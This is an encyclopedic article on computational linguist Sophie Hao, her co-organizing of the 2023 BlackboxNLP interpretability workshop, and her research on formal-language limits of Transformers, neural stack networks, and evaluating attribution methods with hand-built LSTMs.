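# Sophie Hao and the BlackboxNLP 2023 workshop on interpreting neural language models

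## The 2023 workshop and Hao's part in it

Sophie Hao is a computational linguist at Boston University who studies how neural networks process language. In 2023, while a fellow at New York University, she was one of six organizers of BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on the same subject. The others were Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, Jaap Jumelet of the University of Amsterdam, Najoung Kim of Boston University, Arya McCarthy of Johns Hopkins University and Hosein Mohebbi of Tilburg University. The workshop, the sixth in the series, took place in Singapore on 7 December 2023 alongside EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The six organizers also edited the proceedings, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023).

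### Interpretability and probing

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words or word pieces in text. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the predictions improve, without anyone writing down the rules the model follows. People can easily observe what the resulting system does, but it is hard to see how it works, which is why the workshop has "black box" in its name. Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes and why it gives the outputs it does.

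Much of this research is about representations. A network turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's. A word's list at a given layer is its representation there. The numbers carry no labels, so researchers need a way to find out what information they contain. The classic method is probing, which means training a simple classifier on the representations. To find out whether a model represents grammatical number, for instance, a researcher collects the representations of many nouns, trains the classifier to sort them into singular and plural, and then tests it on nouns that were not in the training data. If it sorts those correctly, the representations contain the information in a form the classifier can use.

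Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2023) used probes this way in *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT*, a paper at the 2023 workshop. They trained BERT, a much-analyzed language model from Google, on text they had altered to protect privacy. The model still encoded properties of single words, but it encoded relations between stretches of text poorly.

Probing has well-known weaknesses. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field, recall that many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A probe that can do that has probably learned the task by itself, and its score is then weak evidence about the network. A network may also hold information that plays no part in its output. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers turn to causal intervention,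 in which they change the network's internal values and observe how the output changes.

The same history explains why the field wanted a workshop. NLP researchers began publishing close analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks around 2016, and interest grew quickly once Transformers, the design behind BERT and most later language models, dominated the standard tasks. Many of these researchers had trouble finding an audience. The first BlackboxNLP, in Brussels in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The workshop moved with its host conferences, and dblp's *BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* lists editions in Florence, online, in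 Punta Cana and in Abu Dhabi between those in Brussels and Singapore.

### The call and the program

A host conference normally leaves a workshop's content to its organizers. ICMI (2025), a conference on multimodal interaction, gave its workshop organizers the usual duties of soliciting submissions, inviting experts, running the reviewing, moderating discussions and panels, and keeping a website. EMNLP's terms in 2023 may have differed in detail, but the BlackboxNLP committee evidently had to do all of these things.

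The organizers invited two kinds of submission in their call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2023). Archival papers ran to eight pages, reported finished work and went through double-blind review, in which neither authors nor reviewers know each other's names. Extended abstracts ran to two pages and could describe work in progress, or work that had already appeared outside NLP. Authors had until 1 September to submit and heard back on 6 October.

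The call lists ten topics. Several concern ways of looking inside a network, namely probing, methods borrowed from neuroscience, and mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside a trained network). Others concern behavior, such as how a network responds to carefully chosen inputs, or how it performs on simplified or formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all balanced strings of brackets). The organizers also asked for work on explanations of single predictions, adversarial examples, software tools, and network designs that are easier to interpret. The last topic is how to evaluate the analyses themselves ("how do we know that the analysis is valid?").

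The organizers received 66 submissions and accepted 46 (about 70%), of which 29 were full papers and 17 were extended abstracts. They did not publish how many submissions were of each type, so the acceptance rate for full papers alone is unknown. The ACL Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page lists 30 entries for the 2023 volume, presumably the 29 full papers and the front matter. That is the fewest of the five volumes from 2021 to 2025, compared with 44 in 2021 and 36 in 2024. The organizers also announced 19 Findings papers, which are peer-reviewed papers that EMNLP had accepted for its companion volume and that a workshop may invite for presentation. The printed program lists 24 Findings posters and 18 extended abstracts, more than the organizers announced, perhaps because some came in after they had written their welcome message. Google and Apple sponsored the event.

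Most of this work appeared in a single ninety-minute poster session. The program listed 63 posters, some of them in an online space for remote participants. Eight of the full papers got talks.

Some of the posters addressed validity directly. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated an earlier test of whether language models are sensitive to negation. Each sentence in that test ends in a blank, and the presence or absence of "not" earlier in the sentence determines whether a particular word can fill it. They found flaws that weakened the original conclusions and rebuilt the test from pairs of inputs that differ only in the negation. Of the four models they tried, only the large version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, showed the expected trends, and even that model often ranked the forbidden word first. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier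 Comprehension in Large Language Models*, similarly criticized earlier work reporting that larger models understand words like "few" worse than smaller ones do. Gupta attributed that result to the testing method and found, using other measures, that larger models get better at telling "few" from "most", though they are still not good at it.

Zhijing Jin, a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich, gave the morning's invited talk, on causal methods. She wrote in her abstract on the BlackboxNLP (2023) website that early studies had found correlations between representations and linguistic properties, and that she wanted to show what causal analysis adds. For studies of behavior, she proposed treating robustness as a comparison between the model's decision process and a human's. In this view, a model is fragile where its output depends causally on things that would not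 influence a person. To study models' internals, she turned to causal intervention and causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular internal component.

Antoine Bosselut of EPFL in Lausanne gave an afternoon talk titled "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning". Language models store knowledge in their weights, and he complained that the best methods for interpreting that knowledge offer little help to anyone who wants to change it. He announced a method for finding small subnetworks that a model depends on for specific pieces of knowledge, and a procedure called RECKONING, in which a model encodes new facts while it is in use and then reasons over them.

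The day ended with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, had coined the term for work on image recognition. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the community around it later moved to language models without engaging the NLP researchers who were already pursuing similar goals. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, often drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk, and until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums. NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the 2023 workshop tried to bridge the gap by inviting mechanistic interpretability researchers onto the panel, which discussed the divide. Citing the recording, they report that Neel Nanda, a leading figure in that community, conceded that its members had begun to engage with general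 machine-learning conferences but not with specialized NLP venues. Nanda himself had a paper in the workshop's morning session.

Neither the call nor the program lists a shared task, a competition in which teams apply their methods to the same problem, data and metrics. BlackboxNLP ran one in 2025, under a committee that did not include Hao.

### Hao's role on the committee

According to the 2023 documents, Hao was an organizer, one of the six named contacts in the call, an editor of the proceedings and a signatory of the joint welcome message. The program also included a Findings poster on how BERT conjugates verbs, which she wrote with Tal Linzen of NYU. Belinkov and Jumelet had Findings posters too. None of the six organizers wrote any of the 29 full papers or the extended abstracts, which were the submissions the committee helped accept.

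No public document identifies which committee member invited Jin and Bosselut, assigned papers to reviewers or drew up the list of topics. The welcome message lists the organizers alphabetically, so the order does not indicate their roles, and authors wrote to one shared e-mail address. The list of 72 reviewers includes Jumelet and Mohebbi but not Hao, which suggests that she did not review submissions but leaves open whether she managed the reviewers. In discussing how the organizers approached the mechanistic interpretability community, Saphra and Wiegreffe single out only Belinkov, who had publicly urged its members to submit to ACL venues. They credit the panel recording to all six organizers.

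The 2023 call appears to be text that one committee passes to the next, so it may not reflect Hao's influence. Two of its ten topics, formal languages and the validity of analysis methods, are close to the center of her own research. But the BlackboxNLP (2026) call, from a committee without her, also lists formal languages, and the opening paragraph about the downside of recent progress reappears almost word for word on later editions' websites.

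In their welcome message, the organizers wrote that the need to understand language systems was "more pertinent than ever", and they praised rigorous study by scholars from diverse backgrounds. Hao may well agree with all of it, but six people signed the message, so it cannot be treated as a statement of her own position either. Her biography on the workshop's website is a better guide to her views. According to it, she is interested in theories of interpretation and explanation, and in how such theories can guide the use and evaluation of methods for analyzing black-box models.

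### Hao's route to the committee, and after

Before she became an organizer, Hao presented at the first three editions of the workshop, all while she was a student. Her ACL Anthology page, *Sophie Hao*, lists the papers. In 2018 she was first author of a paper on neural networks with an attached stack, a simple last-in, first-out memory. A year later she was one of six authors of a follow-up that looked for sentence structure in how such networks use their stacks. In 2020 she was the sole author of a paper on attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. She tested them on networks whose weights she had set by hand.

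She had studied mathematics and linguistics at the University of Chicago before completing a joint doctorate in computer science and linguistics at Yale in 2022. It was Yale's first joint degree of that kind, according to Boston University's *Sophie Hao joins the faculty!*. Her advisers were Bob Frank and Dana Angluin, who both co-wrote the 2018 stack paper. She also published a theorem with them in 2022 about what certain idealized Transformers can and cannot recognize. Her dissertation was on attribution methods in NLP, so it continued the work she had presented at the workshop in 2020.

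When she helped run BlackboxNLP, Hao was a Faculty Fellow at NYU's Center for Data Science. Her profile on the conference-video site Underline, *Sophie Hao*, describes the post as "postdoc without a supervisor". How she joined the committee is not on record, but it was not unusual for frequent presenters at the workshop to become organizers. Jumelet had published his first paper at the 2018 workshop and presented at every edition after it. Belinkov, the committee's veteran, had already co-organized three editions.

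Hao later became an assistant professor of linguistics at Boston University, where Kim, her fellow organizer, already taught. In October 2025 the linguistics department announced that she had been awarded a Moorman-Simon Career Development Professorship, which goes to junior faculty whose work crosses disciplines. According to Boston University's *Professor Sophie Hao awarded a Moorman-Simon Career Development Professorship* (2025), she applies methods from linguistics, computer science, cognitive science and philosophy to language models.

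Hao left the BlackboxNLP committee after 2023. Aaron Mueller and Hanjie Chen replaced her and McCarthy for BlackboxNLP (2024), held in Miami, and edited its proceedings with Belinkov, Kim, Jumelet and Mohebbi. By BlackboxNLP (2025), in Suzhou, Jumelet had also left, and Gabriele Sarti and Dana Arad had joined. Of the six 2023 organizers, only Belinkov and Mohebbi were still on the committee for BlackboxNLP (2026), in Budapest.

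Hao's recent research goes well beyond interpretability. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig, Linzen and Hao, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models assign to sentences with human judgments of their acceptability, and found that a common formula overcorrects for sentence length and word frequency. Hao also worked with six co-authors on a 2025 dataset of 40,000 toxicity ratings of social media posts by people from different identity groups. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) showed that measurable features of style distinguish human writing from AI-generated text much better than from text an AI has only edited. The work furthest from linguistics is *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026), an economic model of the companies that train large language models.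 It concluded that current growth in training budgets can be profit-maximizing only on its most permissive assumptions, and not if data runs short or hardware stops improving. Her co-author, William Merrill, had also worked with her on both of the early stack papers.

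## Formal languages as a way to understand networks

In a 2022 talk at the University of Notre Dame, *Understanding RNNs and Transformers using Formal Languages*, Hao explained why she studies formal languages, one of the topics in the 2023 call. She started from a remark by computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who traced the need for interpretability to "an incompleteness in the problem formulation". If engineers could write down exactly what a system should do, they could test it against that description and would have less reason to look inside. Nobody has written down the complete rules of English, so even if a network handles ten thousand English test sentences correctly, no one can check systematically that it will handle the rest as intended.

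A formal language has a rule that determines exactly which strings belong to it. PARITY, for example, is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s, so it includes 0110 but not 0111. The rule applies to strings of any length, including ones far longer than those in a network's training data, so "generalizing as intended" has an exact meaning. Hao supported the argument with three case studies: a theorem about Transformers, experiments on networks with stacks, and hand-built networks for testing interpretability methods.

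### The theorem about hard attention

In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) asked which formal languages a Transformer can recognize given the right weights. A Transformer passes a string through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through several attention heads. Each head scores all the positions and combines their values according to the scores. Real models use soft attention, a weighted average in which every position gets some weight. The paper studies hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count. If positions tie for the top score, unique hard attention copies the value at the leftmost one, while averaging hard attention takes the mean of the tied values.

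The paper defines two models with unique hard attention. The first resembles a practical network, with lists of rational numbers as values and small neural networks as the functions between them. The second allows any values and any functions. The theorem covers both, so the limit comes from the attention mechanism and the fixed number of layers, and better arithmetic would not remove it.

The limit is a class of languages called AC0. A Boolean circuit feeds bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, and here the AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so recognizing a language requires a family of circuits, one per length. A language is in AC0 if some family recognizes it with depth bounded by a constant and size that grows at most polynomially with the input length *n*. PARITY, the language of bit strings with an even number of 1s, is not in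 AC0. A shallow circuit can compare the input with every string in PARITY, but half of all strings qualify, which means 524,288 strings for 20 bits and twice as many for each further bit. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no constant-depth circuit family can recognize PARITY with polynomial size.

Hao and colleagues proved their theorem by converting any Transformer with unique hard attention into such a family of circuits:

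1. They rewrite the Transformer so that each position simply stores everything it has received. At the start, a position holds its symbol, its index and the length of the string. Each layer adds whatever the heads copied. Only the order of the attention scores matters, so whole-number ranks can replace them.
2. They count the bits. Writing down an index takes about log *n* bits. With *H* heads, a position holds *H* + 1 earlier values after one layer and (*H* + 1)ᴷ starting values after *K* layers. Neither *H* nor *K* depends on the length of the string, so everything a position stores fits into a constant times log *n* bits.
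3. They build the circuits by brute force. Listing all cases of a function of *m* bits takes up to 2ᵐ entries, which is hopeless when *m* is the length of the string. But when *m* is, say, 3 log₂ *n*, the list has only *n*³ entries. Shallow circuits of polynomial size can therefore compute every score. A few more levels of gates compare the scores, find the leftmost maximum and pass on its value.

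The number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has constant depth, and every language these Transformers recognize is in AC0. PARITY is not in AC0, so no such Transformer recognizes it. Michael Hahn had already proved this in 2020, but the new proof is simpler and covers more languages.

The second step also gives some intuition for the result. With two layers and three heads, the last position holds copies of at most 16 symbols, but flipping any single bit in a string of 100 changes the parity. The choice of which symbols to copy can carry some information about the rest of the string, and the paper describes a two-layer network that recognizes palindromes this way. Its first layer compares each position with its mirror image, and in the second layer the last position checks for a mismatch. One mismatch is enough to show that a string is not a palindrome, but no similar check determines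 parity.

The second step of the proof fails with averaging, because the mean over an arbitrary set of positions can take exponentially many values, too many for log *n* bits. Averaging also lets the network recognize languages outside AC0, such as MAJORITY, the set of strings with at least as many 1s as 0s. A head that scores all positions equally outputs the fraction of 1s, and the network only has to check whether that is at least half. PARITY is harder even with averaging, because the answer flips each time the fraction rises, as from 50/100 to 51/100 to 52/100.

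### How close the models are to real Transformers

The 2022 paper left open the question of soft attention, which practical models use. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), William Merrill and two co-authors had objected that hard attention is a strong assumption. They proved that transformers with averaging attention and floating-point numbers stay within TC0, a larger class whose circuits may also contain majority gates. PARITY is in TC0, so this bound does not rule it out.

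The languages a soft-attention Transformer can recognize depend heavily on its numerical precision, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. With a fixed number of bits, it recognizes only languages in AC0, the same limit as in the 2022 theorem. If the number of bits grows with log *n*, the limit rises to TC0. Real hardware has fixed precision, but theorists mostly prefer to assume growing precision, since a fixed number of bits prevents a head from spreading its attention evenly over ever longer strings.

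David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer soft-attention Transformer for PARITY by hand in 2022, though it had to be given each position's index as a fraction of the total length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer is not enough. They used average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For PARITY on strings of length *n* it equals *n*, while for any function a one-layer Transformer computes, it grows no faster than √*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. They also constructed a four-layer soft-attention Transformer that computes PARITY using position information that does not depend on the length of the string. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that one layer with *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits but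 not of *k* + 1.

The bigger change is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers. A model could solve PARITY easily by writing down the running parity after each bit. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that averaging-attention Transformers with a polynomial number of such steps recognize exactly the languages that an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time. Most current language models reason this way, so the AC0 theorem is best read as a limit on a single pass through an idealized network. The theorem also concerns what some setting of the weights could do, and doesn't predict what training will find. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking such results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

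### What networks learn in training

Hao had started with experiments on training networks. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) attached a stack to recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The network could push a new item onto the stack or pop the top one, which suits nested structure because the most recently opened bracket is always on top. The part of the network that operated the stack was either a simple linear layer with no memory of its own or an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with its own memory. The researchers trained each design ten times on 800 examples per task and tested it on strings roughly twice as long as the training strings.

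On string reversal, the linear version learned the textbook strategy of pushing every symbol and then popping them in reverse order. Its median accuracy on the longer strings was 100%, but the worst of the ten runs scored 49.3%, so training was unreliable. The LSTM with a stack pushed and popped uniformly throughout, and the authors concluded that it was relying on its own memory. It reached only 71.0%, barely above the 68.6% of an LSTM without a stack.

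Another task was a running version of PARITY, in which the network reports after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The LSTM with a stack had a median of 100% on strings twice the training length. A machine that reads in sequence needs just one bit of memory for this task, but it is awkward for a Transformer, which processes all positions in parallel. The difficulty of PARITY therefore depends on the architecture.

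On matching brackets, the linear version with a stack never popped anything and used the top item as unstructured memory. It still scored 80.3%. In the training data, 43.8% of opening brackets came directly before their closing partners, and a crude rule with no memory gets 71.9% of the predictions right. Hao and colleagues suggested that examples requiring a stack are too rare for the network to learn the stack strategy through step-by-step training. Later work supports both the promise of stacks and the limits of ordinary memory. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019), most networks with an external memory learned reversal perfectly and used the memory as intended. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), an LSTM with attention reversed strings of about 10 symbols perfectly but failed at about 50.

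*Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks* (Merrill, Khazan and colleagues, 2019), the follow-up that Hao co-wrote, moved to English. The researchers trained stack networks that could push with variable strength on Wikipedia text. The networks pushed harder after words that need an object, such as prepositions and transitive verbs. They took push strength as a measure of how large a phrase each word opens, and built trees by splitting each sentence at its strongest push, then splitting the parts in the same way. On a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with experts' trees, the trees from the better of two networks scored 31.2. Trees that always branch to the right scored 13.1, and trees from two versions of a network designed to find syntax scored 26.3 and 37.4.

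A plain LSTM was slightly better at predicting words than the network with a stack, but the stack helped networks trained specifically to choose between singular and plural verbs. When four other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, the best stack network got 85.6% right and the LSTM 78.6%. The study also has the problem Hao described in her talk. Reversal has one correct output, but for English the only standard was a set of trees drawn by annotators. When a network attaches a prepositional phrase higher than the annotators did, the score alone doesn't show whose analysis is better.

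*Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023), presented at the 2023 workshop, used formal languages that imitate human grammar more closely. In some Swiss German clauses, all the nouns come first and their verbs follow in the same order, so the links between nouns and verbs cross. Context-free grammars, which only nest phrases inside one another, cannot describe this pattern. Many linguists therefore think that natural language is mildly context-sensitive, meaning that describing it takes a grammar slightly more powerful than a context-free one. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld trained Transformers and LSTMs on eleven languages around this level, three times each, and tested them on new strings of familiar lengths and on two sets of longer strings. The results for four of the languages, in percent, were as follows:

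| Language | Model | Familiar lengths | Longer | Longer still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (a string, then the same string again) | Transformer | 99.5 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| | LSTM | 97.2 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Crossing (aⁿbᵐcⁿdᵐ) | Transformer | 100 | 92.3 | 27.0 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 99.2 | 81.3 |
| Agreement (aⁿbⁿcⁿ) | Transformer | 100 | 100 | 36.0 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MIX (equally many a, b and c in any order) | Transformer | 100 | 65.6 | 45.7 |
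| | LSTM | 100 | 70.3 | 49.0 |

(The figures are accuracies, except for MIX, where they are F1 scores.)

The copying result shows the value of Hao's method. The Transformer was almost perfect on strings it had never seen when the copied part had at most 11 symbols, but it did no better than chance at 12. A test on familiar lengths alone would have suggested that it had learned to copy. The way the network represents positions may be part of the problem. The Transformers in the crossing and agreement rows had no explicit position information. With standard position information, accuracy on the longer crossing strings dropped from 92.3% to 7.2%.

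A language's grammatical complexity did little to predict how well the Transformer handled it. The Transformer failed as badly on longer palindromes, which are context-free, as it did on copying, which is not context-free. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld tentatively concluded that the linguists' hierarchy of grammars does not match what Transformers can do as well as circuit classes seem to. Hao and colleagues had made a similar observation in 2022.

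### Does any of this carry over to natural language?

Hao's argument favors formal languages because their right answers are known, but theorems about them may not matter for natural language. English grammar has no obvious rule that requires checking whether a count is even. Matched brackets seem more relevant, and with unlimited nesting they are also outside AC0. But other researchers had shown that a Transformer with unique hard attention can recognize brackets nested to any fixed depth, and people rarely nest clauses more than a few levels deep, so the limit may never matter for an actual sentence.

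Training experiments provide better evidence of a connection. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models briefly on a formal language and then on English web text. A language with many types of bracket that may cross each other worked best. After starting on that language, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% less training text to reach the same prediction quality. Starting on random strings made models worse, so the benefit came from structure of some kind. Removing attention heads showed that the ones the model had acquired on brackets remained important for English syntax.

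The benefit depended on the formal language and the amount of training. Copying did not improve the prediction of English, although it raised scores on a grammar test, and too much bracket training was harmful. Hu and colleagues had predicted that a useful language would be hierarchical and simple enough for Transformers to learn at any length. The best-performing language met both conditions. The runner-up for predicting English, properly nested brackets of many types, was not simple enough in this sense but still beat single-type brackets, which met both conditions. So some formal languages share something with natural language that networks can use, but finding out which ones requires an experiment on natural language.

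### Explanation and the feeling of understanding

Whether a formal model explains anything about human language also depends on what counts as an explanation. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) addresses that question in a reply to the linguist Cristiano Chesi. Generative linguistics, the tradition founded by Noam Chomsky, explains language through underlying systems of rules that are partly innate. In 2023, Steven Piantadosi declared that language models refute it. Chesi did not necessarily accept that, but he saw a crisis in the field. In his view, it lacks rigor, has no comprehensive and consistent theory of syntax, and needs precisely stated principles that everyone tests on the same facts.

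Hao argues that the crisis is mainly social. The two camps work with such different concepts and standards of evidence, she says, that neither can win the argument by the other's standards. On innate knowledge, for example, Piantadosi's side treats language models as proof that learning from data is enough. Hao points out that these models are not blank slates, since their mathematical structure limits the patterns they can capture, and she cites her own 2022 theorem among the evidence. She writes that language-model research has thrived because it became useful to many people outside the field, while generative linguists mostly explain language to one another.

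She also offers a reason for the lack of rigor. Citing philosophers and psychologists, she says that people judge an explanation partly by whether it gives them a sense of understanding. Vague formalism and tidied data make an analysis easier to follow, so they can make it seem more explanatory. A field that values explanation above all else would then reward clarity at the expense of precision. This is plausible, but she does not test it on linguists, and other causes could produce the same habits.

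Some of her opponents' arguments remain strong. Piantadosi can say that models learned a great deal of grammar without the principles that generative theories call essential. Hao replies that Chomsky's early claims about probability were aimed at a cruder theory of learning, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Chesi's demand for precise principles and shared tests is close to what Hao values in formal languages, and she accepts that rigor would help. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz had answered Piantadosi that a scientific theory must "elucidate and explain", which large language models largely fail to do. They also claimed that corporate research does not count as science. Hao replies that science involves more than explanation, and that research by companies has taught linguists a lot. This fairly answers the claim about corporate research, but it does not show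 that a language model explains language. Interpretability research exists largely because a network can predict well without improving its makers' understanding.

Hao's point about the feeling of understanding also applies to interpretability. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld published striking pictures of attention, including a checkerboard in which each symbol attends to its partner in the crossing language. They said they had picked the heads with the clearest patterns from their best runs. They also warned that they could not say how attention contributed to the answers, because they had not examined the other heads or the rest of the network.

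## Testing interpretability methods against known answers

The 2023 call for papers included the question of how researchers can know that an analysis is valid. This is hard to answer because they usually apply their methods to trained networks that nobody fully understands. Suppose an attribution method produces a heatmap of a sentence, in which darker words supposedly mattered more to the network's output, and the word "not" is pale. Either "not" had little effect on the output or the method is wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the heatmap.

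### Networks with weights set by hand

At the 2020 workshop, Hao proposed testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings she already knew. For *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020), she built four LSTMs, networks whose memory is a list of numbers. Values between 0 and 1, called gates, control how much of that memory the network keeps and how much new information it adds. Training normally sets the weights that determine the gates, but Hao chose every weight herself so that each network followed a procedure she had picked. She called these white-box networks.

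Two of the networks solve the same task. They read a string of the letters a, b, c and d and answer "true" if it contains an a with a b somewhere after it, or likewise b then c, c then d, or d then c. Other letters may come in between. Both networks solve the task perfectly, but they work differently:

- The counter network keeps seven counters. Four count how often each letter has occurred, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. After the input aacb, the letter counters stand at 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the pair counters at 1, 0 and 0, because the b completes a pair with the a's before it. One completed pair is enough for "true".
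- The automaton network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to the symbol it reads. The memory holds only the current state and the latest symbol, and the network overwrites both at every step.

For aacb, the two a's and the b decide the answer and the c is irrelevant, so Hao expected a good heatmap to highlight exactly those three letters. She tested five attribution methods:

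- Occlusion replaces a symbol's input numbers with zeros and measures how much the output score changes.
- Saliency takes the derivative of the output score, meaning how fast it would change if the input numbers changed slightly.
- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the input number itself.
- Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from an all-zero input to the real one, and then multiplies by the input. For an input number *x*ᵢ and output score *y*, the result is *x*ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ(α*x*) dα.
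- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this backward through the network until it reaches the input.

Hao also ran an ablation test on 100 random strings whose answer was "true". She deleted the symbol with the highest score, recomputed the heatmap, and repeated this until no pair was left. A good method finds the decisive symbols early, so a lower share of deleted symbols is better. The test suits this task because any string of these letters is a valid input, whereas deleting words from an English sentence often leaves nonsense.

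| Method | Highlighted in aacb, counter network | Highlighted in aacb, automaton network | Share deleted, counter network | Share deleted, automaton network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | b | second a, c, b | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | mostly later letters | b | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | b | b | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | both a's, b | no clear pattern | 47.5% | 94.9% |
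| LRP | b | b | 64.3% | 96.0% |

Deleting symbols in random order required removing 96.1% of the string, and the best possible order required removing 42.7%. By comparison, integrated gradients was close to perfect on the counter network and almost useless on the automaton network, although the two networks give the same answer to every input.

On the counter network, occlusion missed both a's because removing one still leaves the other to pair with the b. On the automaton network, blanking a symbol resets the memory to its starting state, which erases everything before that symbol. Blanking the irrelevant c leaves only the final b to read, which changes the answer, so the c gets a score. Blanking the first a leaves acb, which is still "true", so that a gets no score.

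Many other failures came from saturation. A gate that is almost fully open or closed barely responds to small changes, so its derivative is close to zero even if the gate is essential to the computation. On Hao's fourth network, which predicts closing brackets with a simulated stack, the three derivative-based methods produced only zeros. LRP highlighted the matching bracket there but failed on a simpler network, whose counter goes up for each a and down for each b. When the counter returned to zero, LRP had nothing to pass backward, so the symbols up to that point got zeros. Hao then made the gates less extreme. At one setting, the network was still 100% accurate and 22.0% of the test strings had these zeros, compared with 99.8% when the gates were more extreme.

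Saturation also weakened the theoretical guarantee that derivative-based methods produce identical heatmaps for any two networks that compute the same function. Hao made three versions of the counter network whose step sizes differed by less than 0.001 and which classified every string identically. Integrated gradients still produced visibly different heatmaps for them. The guarantee holds because the three functions are not exactly equal, but it offers little reassurance in practice.

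Hao concluded that people should view attribution heatmaps with skepticism. However, her hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *MIB* about a later benchmark with hand-crafted circuits, whose tasks are relatively simple. This objection applies less to Hao's counter network, because earlier research she cites found that LSTMs naturally learn to use their memory as counters. The automaton network is more artificial, and she gives no evidence that training produces anything like it. Hao replies that nobody knows what kind of computation a trained network performs, so nobody can tell whether a given method suits it. That justifies caution, but her experiments can't show how often heatmaps of trained networks are wrong.

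Her expected answers are also open to dispute. Occlusion measures what happens when one symbol is removed, and removing one of two a's doesn't change the answer. Someone who wants to know which individual symbols are necessary for the network's answer might accept that heatmap as correct. People can therefore disagree about what an explanation should highlight even when they know exactly how the network works.

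### Checking what an explanation predicts

Researchers can test an explanation of a trained language model by checking the predictions that follow from it, even though nobody has a list of correct answers for the model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a paper at the workshop, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for the largest set of automatic explanations then available. Researchers at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL respond to, such as "days of the week". A neuron here is a single number inside the network, and it is active when above zero.

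OpenAI's method also scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from the description alone, then correlating the predictions with the real activity. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%, so they tested only the descriptions with the highest scores.

They first tested the descriptions by observation. If a description is right, the neuron should be active on everything that fits it and on nothing else. To look for missing activity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To look for unexpected activity, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

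The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit those descriptions. The combined F1 score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

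Within this group, GPT-4's confidence scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 scores, so they did not indicate quality. Huang and colleagues explain that a poor description can score well because OpenAI's method used only ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. For example, if a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001", the error shows up only if a sample contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error in five random samples is about 0.5%.

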